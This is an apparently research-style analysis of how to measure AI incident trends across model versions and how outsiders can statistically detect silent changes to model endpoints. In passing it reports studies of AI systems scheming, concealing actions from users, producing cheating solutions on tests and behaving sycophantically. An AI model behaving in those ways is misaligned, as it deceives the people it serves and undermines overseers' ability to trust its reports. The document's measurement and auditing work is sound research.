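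All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an old version causes 20 incidents per 100 million user-weeks, a faulty update to it causes 100, and a newer, more capable version causes 10. In the table, one unit of use is 100 million user-weeks.

| Quarter | Use of old version | Use of faulty update | Use of newer version | Incidents | Incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 20 |
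| 2 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 380 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 400 | 13.3 |

The product's failure rate rises by about a quarter, then falls to a third below its starting level. An analyst who has only the incident counts sees them double as the product becomes more capable, and may conclude that capability makes failures more common.

The rates for each version lead to a different conclusion again. The old version never changed. The faulty update may have been just as capable as the version it replaced, but its incident rate was five times as high, so it caused 26% of the incidents in the second quarter with one fifteenth of the use. The newer version had half the incident rate of the old one, but the product rate understates this improvement because a third of the use in the third quarter was still on the old version.

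Even if we know how much people used each version in a single quarter, we can't work out each version's incident rate from that quarter's total. The 400 incidents in the third quarter fit rates of 20 for the old version and 10 for the newer one. They also fit rates of 10 and 15, which would make the newer version more dangerous. The first-quarter data rule out the second pair only if the old version's rate has stayed the same since, and a new system prompt or a different mix of users could have changed it.

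If the rates stay constant, several quarters of usage figures by version are enough to recover every rate, even if nobody identifies any incident's version. The first quarter gives a rate of 20 incidents per unit of use for the old version. In the second, the old version accounts for 280 of the 380 incidents, which leaves 100 for one unit of the faulty update. In the third, it accounts for 200 of the 400, which leaves 200 for 20 units of the newer version, or 10 per unit. Real counts vary by chance, but with numbers this large the standard error would be about 28 for the faulty update and 1.2 for the newer version, so both rates would still be clearly different from the old version's. Weekly usage figures by version, published by the company, would help such a study more than version labels on a few extra incidents.

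The number of recorded incidents also depends on whether anyone notices and reports the harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that raw counts mix detection and reporting with exposure and the rate of harm. If journalists are twice as likely to report a failure by a new model, its failure rate will appear twice as high. Routing messages by topic adds another bias, because the versions then receive different kinds of message.

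Incident reporting may have changed quickly in September 2026. On 16 September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally. Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If even a small share of these reach the public databases, 2026 will look far worse than 2025, partly because companies searched harder for incidents.

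### When some incidents have the wrong version

Suppose two versions have equal exposure, and analysts assign a share *m* of each version's incidents to the other one. If the true rates are *a* and *b*, the observed rates are:

- first version: (1 − *m*)*a* + *mb*
- second version: (1 − *m*)*b* + *ma*

The observed difference is therefore (1 − 2*m*)(*b* − *a*). With true rates of 10 and 20 and *m* = 0.3, the versions appear to have rates of 13 and 17, so the second looks only 31% more dangerous than the first when it is actually twice as dangerous. The difference disappears at *m* = 0.5 and reverses above that.

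An analyst who knew *m* could correct for this by dividing the observed difference by 1 − 2*m*, but nobody knows *m* for a public database. Here, dividing 4 by 0.4 recovers the true difference of 10 but also makes random errors two and a half times as large.

Errors that mostly go in one direction are worse. Suppose the older version has an incident rate of 20 and the newer one has a rate of 10. If analysts wrongly assign 30% of the older version's incidents to the newer one but make no mistakes the other way, the observed rates are 14 and 16, and the safer version looks more dangerous.

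People who date an incident by its report instead of the event tend to make this kind of mistake, as in the bromide case. Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days among 75 incidents involving driverless cars. In the AI Incident Database, the record of the shooting at Florida State University gives the date of the attack, 17 April 2025, but cites 2026 allegations about ChatGPT. Anyone who went by the date of the allegations would look at models that did not exist at the time of the shooting.

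Using the date of the event avoids this error but makes recent versions look too safe, because many of their incidents have not been reported yet. Suppose reporting delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 170 days. After 90 days of steady use, only about 22% of a new version's incidents would have been reported, while the record for a version withdrawn two years ago would be nearly complete. The new version would seem more than four times as safe as an equally dangerous old one. Reporting delays may be shorter or longer for chatbots than for driverless cars, but any study that compares the latest model with older ones has to correct for them. Abraham and colleagues do this by "nowcasting", which uses past delays to estimate how many incidents have yet to be reported.

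### When most incidents have no version

An analyst can leave out an incident that has no version label, guess its version, or work out how much the result could change depending on which version was involved. Suppose a database has 100 incidents, of which 30 involved the old version, 10 the new one and 60 an unknown version, and that both versions had the same exposure.

If all 60 unknown incidents involved the old version, the totals are 90 old and 10 new, and the new version's rate is 0.11 times the old one's. If they all involved the new version, the totals are 30 old and 70 new, and its rate is 2.33 times the old one's. The data therefore can't show whether the new version is safer or more dangerous than the old one.

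Leaving out the unknown incidents gives a ratio of 0.33, which is correct only if they divide between the versions as the known ones do. This is doubtful because reports of some kinds of incident name the model more often than reports of others do. The new version is safer unless it accounts for more than 40 of the 60 unknown incidents. An analyst with independent reasons to think that unlikely can still conclude that the new version is safer, but that conclusion depends on those reasons as well as on the database.

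How much people used each version matters just as much. If they used the new version twice as much as the old one, both limits halve, to 0.06 and 1.17. If the analyst knows only that people used the new version between half and twice as much as the old one, the range widens to between 0.06 and 4.67.

Labels are much sparser in real databases. On the AI Incident Database's ChatGPT page, about 8 of 81 records name a model. Even if all eight referred to older models and both generations had equal use, the ratio of new-model to old-model failures could be anywhere from 0 to about 9.

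Labeling a few more incidents would not help much. If the old version caused three quarters of the incidents, and editors label the same share of each version's incidents, they would have to label more than two thirds of the total to be certain of the trend's direction, whichever version caused the rest. Even if the old version caused every incident, they would have to label more than half.

### Published claims based on counts

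On its page about developers, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that incidents associated with OpenAI "increased dramatically in 2023" after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The public couldn't use ChatGPT before its launch, so almost any incident rate would have produced a jump in reported incidents. The increase therefore can't show that OpenAI's systems became more dangerous as they became more capable. On its main tracker page, the Initiative advises readers to treat trends as indicative because people report incidents voluntarily.

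Some incidents logged under a product have little to do with its model's capabilities. The AI Incident Database's entries for ChatGPT include a Mac app that stored conversations in unencrypted files and a phishing campaign that imitated OpenAI's subscription emails. A different model would not have prevented either incident, but both add to the count, and a more popular product attracts more imitators.

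*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from counts of AI incidents of every kind. It cites figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls the rise a sign of "a widening gap between deployment pace and assurance capacity", meaning that companies release systems faster than anyone can check them.

The rising incident counts may mean that AI is failing more often, but they also fit a falling failure rate. The AI Index's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT's traffic rose from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion in June 2025, according to figures cited in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). If all AI use had grown as fast, incidents per message would have fallen by about 73%. This is not a usable estimate of the real rate, because the AI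 Index also counts harms from technologies other than chatbots. TIME quotes Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, as saying that the AI Incident Database puts driverless cars and chatbots together without a comprehensive structure, which makes trends very hard to see.

*The Watchtower Imperative* adds that the counts are severe underestimates. This is probably right, but it does not make the trend more reliable. The trend is unaffected if databases miss the same share of incidents every year, but if that share changes, the real trend could be steeper or flatter than it looks.

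*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects monthly counts from the OECD's incident monitor to 2030. It uses data from January 2018 to October 2024, when the monthly count passed 500 in late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The projection uses exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight. In the worst case, the monitor would record more than 2,500 incidents and hazards a month, and in the best case, fewer than at present.

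This could help a regulator estimate how many reports its staff will have to read. It is much less useful for forecasting danger, because the versions people will use in 2030 do not exist yet and nobody knows their incident rates.

The OECD's numbers also include many repeats. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and articles that combined several stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

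Counting victims instead of entries can distort the trend further. In the AI Incident Database, the same researchers found 2 matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their software estimated 2 harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two broad entries, neither of which described a sudden change in any model. One was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

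### Claims that take use into account

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, reports that incidents are falling relative to use. It combines the AI Incident Database with other sources, including notices under the EU's Digital Services Act and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Dividing incidents by use is the right approach, but the biases the study lists show how difficult it is to count incidents.

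As AI becomes routine, journalists may ignore failures they would once have covered, which would make the decline look larger than it is. According to the study, this effect probably far outweighs the extra reporting that comes with public attention. Anthropic's figures include banned accounts, so they rise when the company gets better at catching misuse, which would make the decline look smaller. The combined index can support a cautious claim that reported trouble has grown more slowly than use, but it cannot show that more capable models are safer, because it combines many models.

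Mengesha and colleagues come closest to the sum of exposure times rate. They ask how many conversations about suicide or self-harm between Americans and chatbots ended with the chatbot encouraging the person or failing to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. They found no direct count, so they built an estimate in steps:

1. They estimated the number of weekly chatbot users in the United States, from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
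2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT.
3. They used OpenAI's tests to estimate how often the default model gave an undesired answer: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. They multiplied the number of conversations by these shares and added up the months.

The result was about 2.4 million harmful conversations out of 4 million in 2024, and 4 million out of 12 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%. This resembles the first invented example, in which incidents rose although people were moving to a safer version.

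The estimate is reliable only if ChatGPT's figures apply to all chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, and the 60% figure applies to every version called GPT-4o and to the models ChatGPT used before it. OpenAI's test conversations were also deliberately difficult, so the true shares of undesired answers were probably lower in both years. There would still be a decline after correcting for this difficulty if the tests exaggerated every version's failures to the same extent.

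Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the harm estimates could be off by a factor of about 2 and the exposure estimates by a factor of about 1.5. Exposure rose and harm per conversation fell in 58.6% of the runs. Both rose in 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% were inconclusive.

Their method, as they acknowledge, cannot detect a problem that appears and disappears within a year. HH, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, was available for only about five days. At the average rate for 2025, Americans had roughly 160,000 relevant conversations in that time. If HH had given an undesired answer in all of them instead of 60%, the year's total of 4 million undesired answers would have risen by less than 2%. So HH's behavior hardly affects the annual trend, and the trend cannot be used to assess HH.

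The declining share of undesired answers also comes from OpenAI's tests, not from incident records. If the tests are sound, the study is good evidence of how two product generations handled one kind of conversation. It does not show that incident databases can detect the same improvement.

### Incidents matched to model releases

Shorter periods make it easier to connect a rise in incidents with particular releases. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems acting against their users' wishes or concealing what they did. A cheap language model selected 183,420 of nearly 3.4 million posts for closer reading. After Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence in each and the researchers removed duplicates, 698 incidents remained. The monthly number rose from 65 in October and November 2025 to 319 in February and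 March 2026, a factor of 4.9.

The researchers compared this with the number of posts that passed the first selection, which grew only 1.7-fold. The comparison makes it less likely that people had simply started posting more about misbehaving AI, but it does not measure how much people used AI agents. A fivefold increase in use would explain the whole rise without any change in the models.

The paper notes that the rise coincided with ten releases, from Grok 4.1 in November to GPT-5.4 in March. With a release every two or three weeks, any rising series would coincide with new models. One of the ten, OpenClaw, is a harness, not a model. Anthropic also cut Claude Code's default reasoning effort in the final month.

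Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting and changes in the models' behaviour as possible causes of the increase, and state that their method cannot compare models. Their data support the claim that people published far more credible examples of such behaviour in early 2026 than a few months earlier.

The method for removing duplicates also relies on product names. It merges similar reports that share a product and a type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if they appeared within 60 days of each other. Two separate failures by different Claude versions could therefore be counted as one incident, which could easily happen at the pace of releases in early 2026.

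Measuring a trend also requires knowing how much each version was used, even when the exact version names are known. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards: 13 involve Mythos Preview, 7 Opus 4.7 and 1 Opus 4.6. These counts depend on how many cases Anthropic described in enough detail, and the list doesn't record how much each model was used, so they don't establish a thirteenfold rise in failures between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. METR presents the cases as examples, and it included only the most interesting of the more than 100 cheating solutions it found in its own tests.

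Researchers can avoid part of the problem by studying the agent's degree of autonomy, which incident reports describe more often than the model version. A news story will often make clear whether a person approved each step, even if it does not name the model. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases by how much autonomy the agent had. Such an analysis can show which kinds of failure go with which degree of autonomy, but it cannot separate the effects of autonomy from those of capability, because companies tend to give newer models more autonomy.

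### Can differences between generations show through?

Someone who wants a general picture of AI safety may argue that these details don't matter, because models improve so much between generations that a few wrong labels and short-lived faulty updates cannot hide the direction of the trend.

The invented quarters support this view. Counting the faulty update as part of the old generation gives 780 incidents in 35 units of use over the three quarters, or 22.3 per unit, compared with 10 for the newer generation. The coarse comparison puts the improvement at 55% instead of 50%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if the faulty update had belonged to the newer generation and accounted for 2 of its 20 units of use, that generation's rate would be 19, and the comparison would hide nearly all of the improvement.

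Potts and Sudhof provide the best evidence that failure rates differ widely between model generations. They took 2,000 conversations in which the user had sent a single message from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, and gave the same messages to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The share of failed answers fell from 41.7% in the original conversations to under 10% with the newer models. The messages are the same in both cases and each newer model is identified, which is almost never true of incident counts. Even if 30% of incidents were assigned to the wrong generation, a fourfold difference would still appear as a factor of about 1.6, assuming equal exposure.

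The experiment was limited to models, not products, because Potts and Sudhof used the API with a one-line system prompt. They could not test long conversations, in which much of the harm in the ChatGPT lawsuits allegedly developed. Opus 4.6 also judged its own answers. Some problems became more common. For example, Sonnet 4.6 gave more than the user wanted in 27.9% of cases, compared with 17.2% for the older models.

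Most of the failures would never reach an incident database. In a larger sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations, users gave no sign of noticing 79% of the failures. A fourfold drop in ordinary wrong answers may therefore coincide with a larger or smaller drop in the rare harms that lead to news reports and lawsuits.

A trend across generations in incident records is credible under these conditions:

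- The difference is larger than the combined uncertainty about use and reporting. If the analyst's figures could be wrong by a factor of 2 for relative use and 1.5 for relative reporting, the rates have to differ by more than a factor of 3.
- The date of the event identifies the generation. This works if a company withdraws one generation as it introduces the next, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 were both available in ChatGPT for months.
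- Versions within a generation, weighted by use, differ less than the generations do.
- The comparison covers one kind of failure and similar users.

OpenAI's results on difficult self-harm conversations easily meet the first condition, since the share of undesired answers fell from about 60% to 8%. The annual estimate by Mengesha and colleagues does not, because the drop from 60% to 33% is only a factor of 1.8. GPT-4o was still the default for more than half of 2025, so the annual average hides much of the difference between the models.

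Successive releases seldom differ enough for the gap to stay clear when some results are attributed to the wrong version. *Claw-Eval* (2026), which tests AI agents, measures how often a model completes the same task in all three attempts. On this measure, three newer models beat their predecessors by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points. With 30% mislabelling, these differences would shrink to between about 1 and 3.5 points, which is within the variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues found for a single model.

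Rankings of different developers' models are somewhat more encouraging. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) concludes that more capable models are generally safer as agents. The best models it tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro, averaged 71 to 75 points, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 63 to 68. Each model's mix of failures also varied by only about 3 percentage points across the three software frameworks used in these tests.

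However, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini-3-Pro mostly failed by leaving out a step, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max more often picked the wrong tool or repeated an action. An agent that deletes the wrong file is more likely to make the news than one that fails to send an email. Incident counts could therefore fall faster than failures do if newer models fail in less newsworthy ways.

Other failures do not decline with capability in the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that many measures of reliability improved only marginally in newer and more accurate models, though safety improved more clearly on one of its two benchmarks. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that more capable models schemed, or misbehaved covertly, more often, with large differences between tasks. It also found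 significantly less scheming in the released version of Claude Opus 4 than in an early version. A single line for "AI failures" against capability would average over these opposite trends.

There is therefore strong evidence that everyday answers improved greatly between models about two years apart, and reasonably strong evidence that ChatGPT's default models became much better at handling conversations about self-harm. Both sets of evidence come from giving known models the same inputs. Incident counts may agree with these results, but the counts available so far could not have established them.

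Replaying failures can also separate the effect of a better model from that of a better configuration. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) replays five past mistakes by coding agents, such as wiping uncommitted notes, with and without the new rule or automatic check its author had added to fix each one. It repeats two of these tests on the older models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. If an old model still fails without the fix but a current one does not, the improvement probably comes from the model. If the current model also fails without the fix, the fix is still preventing the failure. However, the author ran each combination on the older models only three times, and three runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 63% with 95% confidence.

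## Detecting from outside that a model has changed

Someone with no access to a company's internal systems can send the same prompts to an API endpoint on two dates and compare the answers. If the answers differ by more than expected by chance, the model version or its configuration has probably changed. After an incident, this test can show whether the current model is the same one that was running on the day of the harm, and therefore whether repeating the user's question is a fair test of what the model did then.

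Comparing single answers is not enough to detect a change, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not remove all of it, because the other requests a server is processing can slightly alter the calculation. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) mentions an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs at temperature zero.

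The tests therefore compare two sets of answers. Several use a permutation test, which computes a distance between the sets, then pools all the answers and splits them at random many times. If only 1% of the random splits have a distance at least as large as the real one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two dated snapshots each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They knew the versions differed and wanted to measure how much. When asked whether 1,000 numbers were prime, GPT-4 was right 84% of the time in its March version and 51% in its June version. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 50% to 76%.

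*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the results showed only a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many readers had inferred. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The study's coding test had a similar flaw, because it failed a correct program if the model had added any text around it.

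The figures above come from a later version of the study, which uses equal numbers of primes and composites. They partly support the critics, since the June version of the model labelled nearly 99% of the numbers composite. The March version correctly labelled about 70% of the composites, so it was not always answering "prime". However, more than half of the composites in that range are even and therefore easy to identify, and the critics had left out numbers with small factors.

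A change in behaviour matters for incident research even if capability stays the same, as it did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. But an analyst who treats every drop on a test as lost capability will assign incidents to the wrong capability level.

### Comparing finished answers

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, ignore whether answers are right and measure features of the text. Their method has four steps:

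1. Ask the model for thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and do the same again later.
2. Compute a simple feature of each text, such as its number of words or how positive it sounds.
3. For every value *x* of the feature, find the share of texts at or below *x* in each sample, *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*). The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between them: *D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|.
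4. Conclude that the model has changed if a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

For example, if 40% of the old texts and 55% of the new ones have at most 100 words, and the gap is no larger at any other word count, *D* is 0.15.

Word count was the most sensitive single feature. The researchers mixed texts from two older OpenAI models in varying proportions. This resembles a gradual rollout, when an endpoint serves two versions at once. With 11,000 texts per sample, word count distinguished mixtures that differed by 3 percentage points in 97% of comparisons, but it never distinguished mixtures that differed by 2 points.

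The method can also detect a changed system prompt. Dima and colleagues told Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", and told it to ignore that statement. The average sentiment of its book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, although individual reviews looked ordinary. Calling it the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered the average, to 0.48, so the direction of a shift doesn't reliably show what the new instruction was.

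Testing many features makes false alarms more likely. With 12 independent features and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Dima and colleagues correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, need far fewer answers because they compare the texts position by position. In a typical test, they send 25 openings of Wikipedia passages and collect ten continuations of each from the endpoint and ten from a reference. The reference can be a copy of the model that the tester runs or the same endpoint at an earlier date. For each pair of continuations of the same passage, they count the positions at which both have the same token. The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

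(average agreement within the reference) + (average agreement within the new sample) − 2 × (average agreement between the two)

Suppose two answers from the same sample agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different samples agree at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, but it would be close to zero for an unchanged model. A permutation test shows whether a distance of 6 is more than chance would produce.

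In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. These alterations included quantisation, in which a provider stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantised models scored about the same as the originals on ordinary benchmarks, given the usual variation between runs, so a steady benchmark score is weak evidence that a provider has not changed a model.

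### Comparing the probabilities behind the answers

Along with each token of the answer, some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest candidates. A tester learns much more from these than from the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. They repeat this about ten times for each of the two dates and average the results for each token. The distance is the mean absolute difference between the averages for the *n* tokens:

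*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*ā*ᵢ(earlier) − *ā*ᵢ(later)|

The prompt can be this short because most changes to a model affect its weights broadly, which slightly shifts the probabilities even after a meaningless letter. These values also vary between identical requests, so the researchers again use a permutation test.

The sensitivity test used 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. Log probability tracking could detect even the smallest alteration, a single step of fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights once based on one example conversation. Across all alterations it scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly tests for a year would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing. Every method had more difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes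 the weights far less.

The main drawback of tests that use log probabilities is that few endpoints return them. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models from many providers. A provider can also block tests unintentionally. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests impossible there.

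A method called B3IT does without log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts after which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, which they call border inputs. If the model gives two tokens the scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature *T* is:

*p*₁ / *p*₂ = exp((*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *T*)

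Suppose an update changes the weights slightly and moves two tokens' scores from an exact tie to a difference of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds go from 50:50 to about 50.2:49.8. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio becomes *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the model goes from picking each token half the time to practically always picking the higher-scoring one. With an ordinary prompt, one token is clearly ahead before and after the update, so the answer stays the same.

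The monitoring works as follows:

1. Send many random, very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Send five of these border inputs 50 times each and record the share of each answer.
3. At each later check, send them three times each and compute the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares.
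4. Report a change if the average distance rises and stays high.

If a prompt used to produce two answers equally often and now produces only one of them, the distance is 0.5. On a benchmark of altered models, B3IT scored 0.9 and cost about $2.20 a year with hourly tests. The next best method that uses only the model's output, a variant of Model Equality Testing, scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

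### Results on commercial endpoints

Parikh's method instead identifies which known model an endpoint most resembles. Parikh recorded 94 models' one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound", then picked the model most likely to have given a new set of answers. With forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

| Method | Period | Endpoints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
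| Model Equality Testing | Summer 2024 | 31, serving four Llama models | 11 differed from the weights Meta had published |
| Log probability tracking | More than four months in 2025 | 189, from 10 providers | 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints |
| B3IT | 23 days, including late January 2026 | 53 | 8 lasting changes |
| One-word answers | October 2026 | 96, serving 13 open models | 92 matched the model they claimed to serve |

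Log probability tracking detected 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and B3IT detected about 2.4. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different rules for flagging a change, so the difference does not show that changes became more frequent. At either rate, a developer who relies on one endpoint for a year should expect a change.

Most of these endpoints served open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected such models. Log probability tracking found no change in OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation, although it flagged one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. Finding no changes in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 per endpoint per year (3 divided by 6.9, a standard approximation for a 95% limit). The method also flagged only large shifts, so the result supports some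 trust in OpenAI's API models but does not prove that they never changed.

Providers rarely confirm the changes that outsiders detect. Of the eight changes B3IT detected, one was corroborated by the changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. In the study of log probability tracking, xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions about suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

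The audit of 96 endpoints cost $7.20 and found one clear substitution. An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave answers typical of Gemma 4, a Google model, and charged for the number of tokens Gemma 4 would use. Of the other three mismatches, one was consistent with a different reasoning setting and two were unresolved.

Unauthorised resellers are much less reliable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints from services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 where the official API is unavailable or too expensive. Eleven failed the identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Someone who reports a failure by "Gemini" after using such a service may unknowingly be naming the wrong model.

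### What an alarm can tell an investigator

Detecting a change requires a baseline collected before it happens. In April 2025, ChatGPT users had the sycophantic GPT-4o update, HH, for only about five days, and a tester who began after the rollback could not have compared HH with anything. A monitor that was already running might also have missed it. The B3IT study counted only changes with at least four days of stable results before and after, and HH was available to all users for only about three days. Log probability tracking compares one day of hourly results with the next, so it could have reacted in time if the API served HH at all.

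These tests also cannot identify the version behind a saved conversation, because they need many new answers to chosen prompts, and an incident usually leaves a few old answers to the user's own questions. A monitor can, however, separate incidents that happened before a change from those that happened after it. If it detects a single change on 10 May, incidents on 3 May and 7 May probably involved the same version and configuration, and one on 15 May probably involved a different one. Even if nobody knows what either version was called, an analyst can at least avoid combining the two periods.

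A monitor's alarm does not show what changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. In controlled tests, it immediately detected a new model, a quantised model and new serving software, but raised the same alarm for each. In December 2025 it reported a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed, so the model's weights may not have changed.

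Some endpoints vary so much that an alarm is no longer useful evidence of a model change. In November 2025, nearly every check of Kimi K2 at DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the same model was completely stable at Moonshot, the company that developed it. Parikh also found that 22 of the 96 endpoints differed measurably from other hosts of the same model, although 18 of those 22 still matched the advertised model. One cause was the reasoning setting. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on almost every request at 11 hosts and on none at three others.

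An alarm set off by a new system prompt or reasoning setting is false if the question is whether the weights have changed. It can still be useful to an incident investigator, because the new prompt or setting may have caused the incident, as when an added instruction made Grok talk about South Africa. In either case, the alarm shows only that someone should look further.

The size of a change is also a poor measure of its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on coding problems, distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy. Distance could be even more weakly linked to safety, because a model's response to the letter "x" doesn't show how it would answer someone who is suicidal. A cheap monitor would be most useful if testers also stored the model's answers to sensitive questions and asked those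 questions again after each alarm.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. An hourly test with a 1% threshold would produce about 88 a year on an endpoint that never changes (8,760 × 0.01). Log probability tracking avoids this by flagging only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, so it misses many small changes.

Small samples can also miss faults that affect only some requests. When Anthropic began misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, a check with 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of including a misrouted one (1 − 0.992¹⁵), assuming the errors were independent.

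### Why an API test may not describe the app

The monitors test APIs, but people in many of the most serious incidents used a consumer app. The app has its own configuration and sometimes a router, and a company can change either without changing the API. A monitor on Anthropic's API would not have detected the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, which did not affect the API.

Outsiders usually cannot find out which API version to test. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine AI developers on what they disclose about changes after release. Seven of them run both an API and a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot used.

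A tester could put Parikh's forty questions to the app itself, since they need no special access. But the app's hidden instructions would affect the answers. In Parikh's experiments, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a sentence giving the model a name and a friendly manner lowered it by 9 to 16 points. A commercial app's instructions may be far longer. Even some APIs seem to add a lot of text, since a one-line question billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o was billed as 1,247 with Grok 4.7.

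Contracts are a further obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader rules against using the service to compete. They propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

### Release notes, identifiers and asking the chatbot

Release notes can give the reason for a change and the name of the new version, which a statistical alarm can't. A note that matches an alarm, as at Together AI, is good evidence of what happened, but a missing note is much weaker evidence that nothing happened. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine developers publish release notes, but fewer than half document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and only two flag changes that affect safety. Only Mistral reported updates to its chatbot in the notes it writes for developers. The gaps in documentation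 are large, although borderline scores could be wrong because one person did the scoring, with a co-author checking the evidence.

A dated identifier saved from an API response is the best of these clues, and the results for OpenAI's endpoints suggest that such identifiers can remain reliable for months. An alias is far less useful. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases in 19 months, so an incident report that gives this name also needs an exact date. Only two of the nine developers publish a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases.

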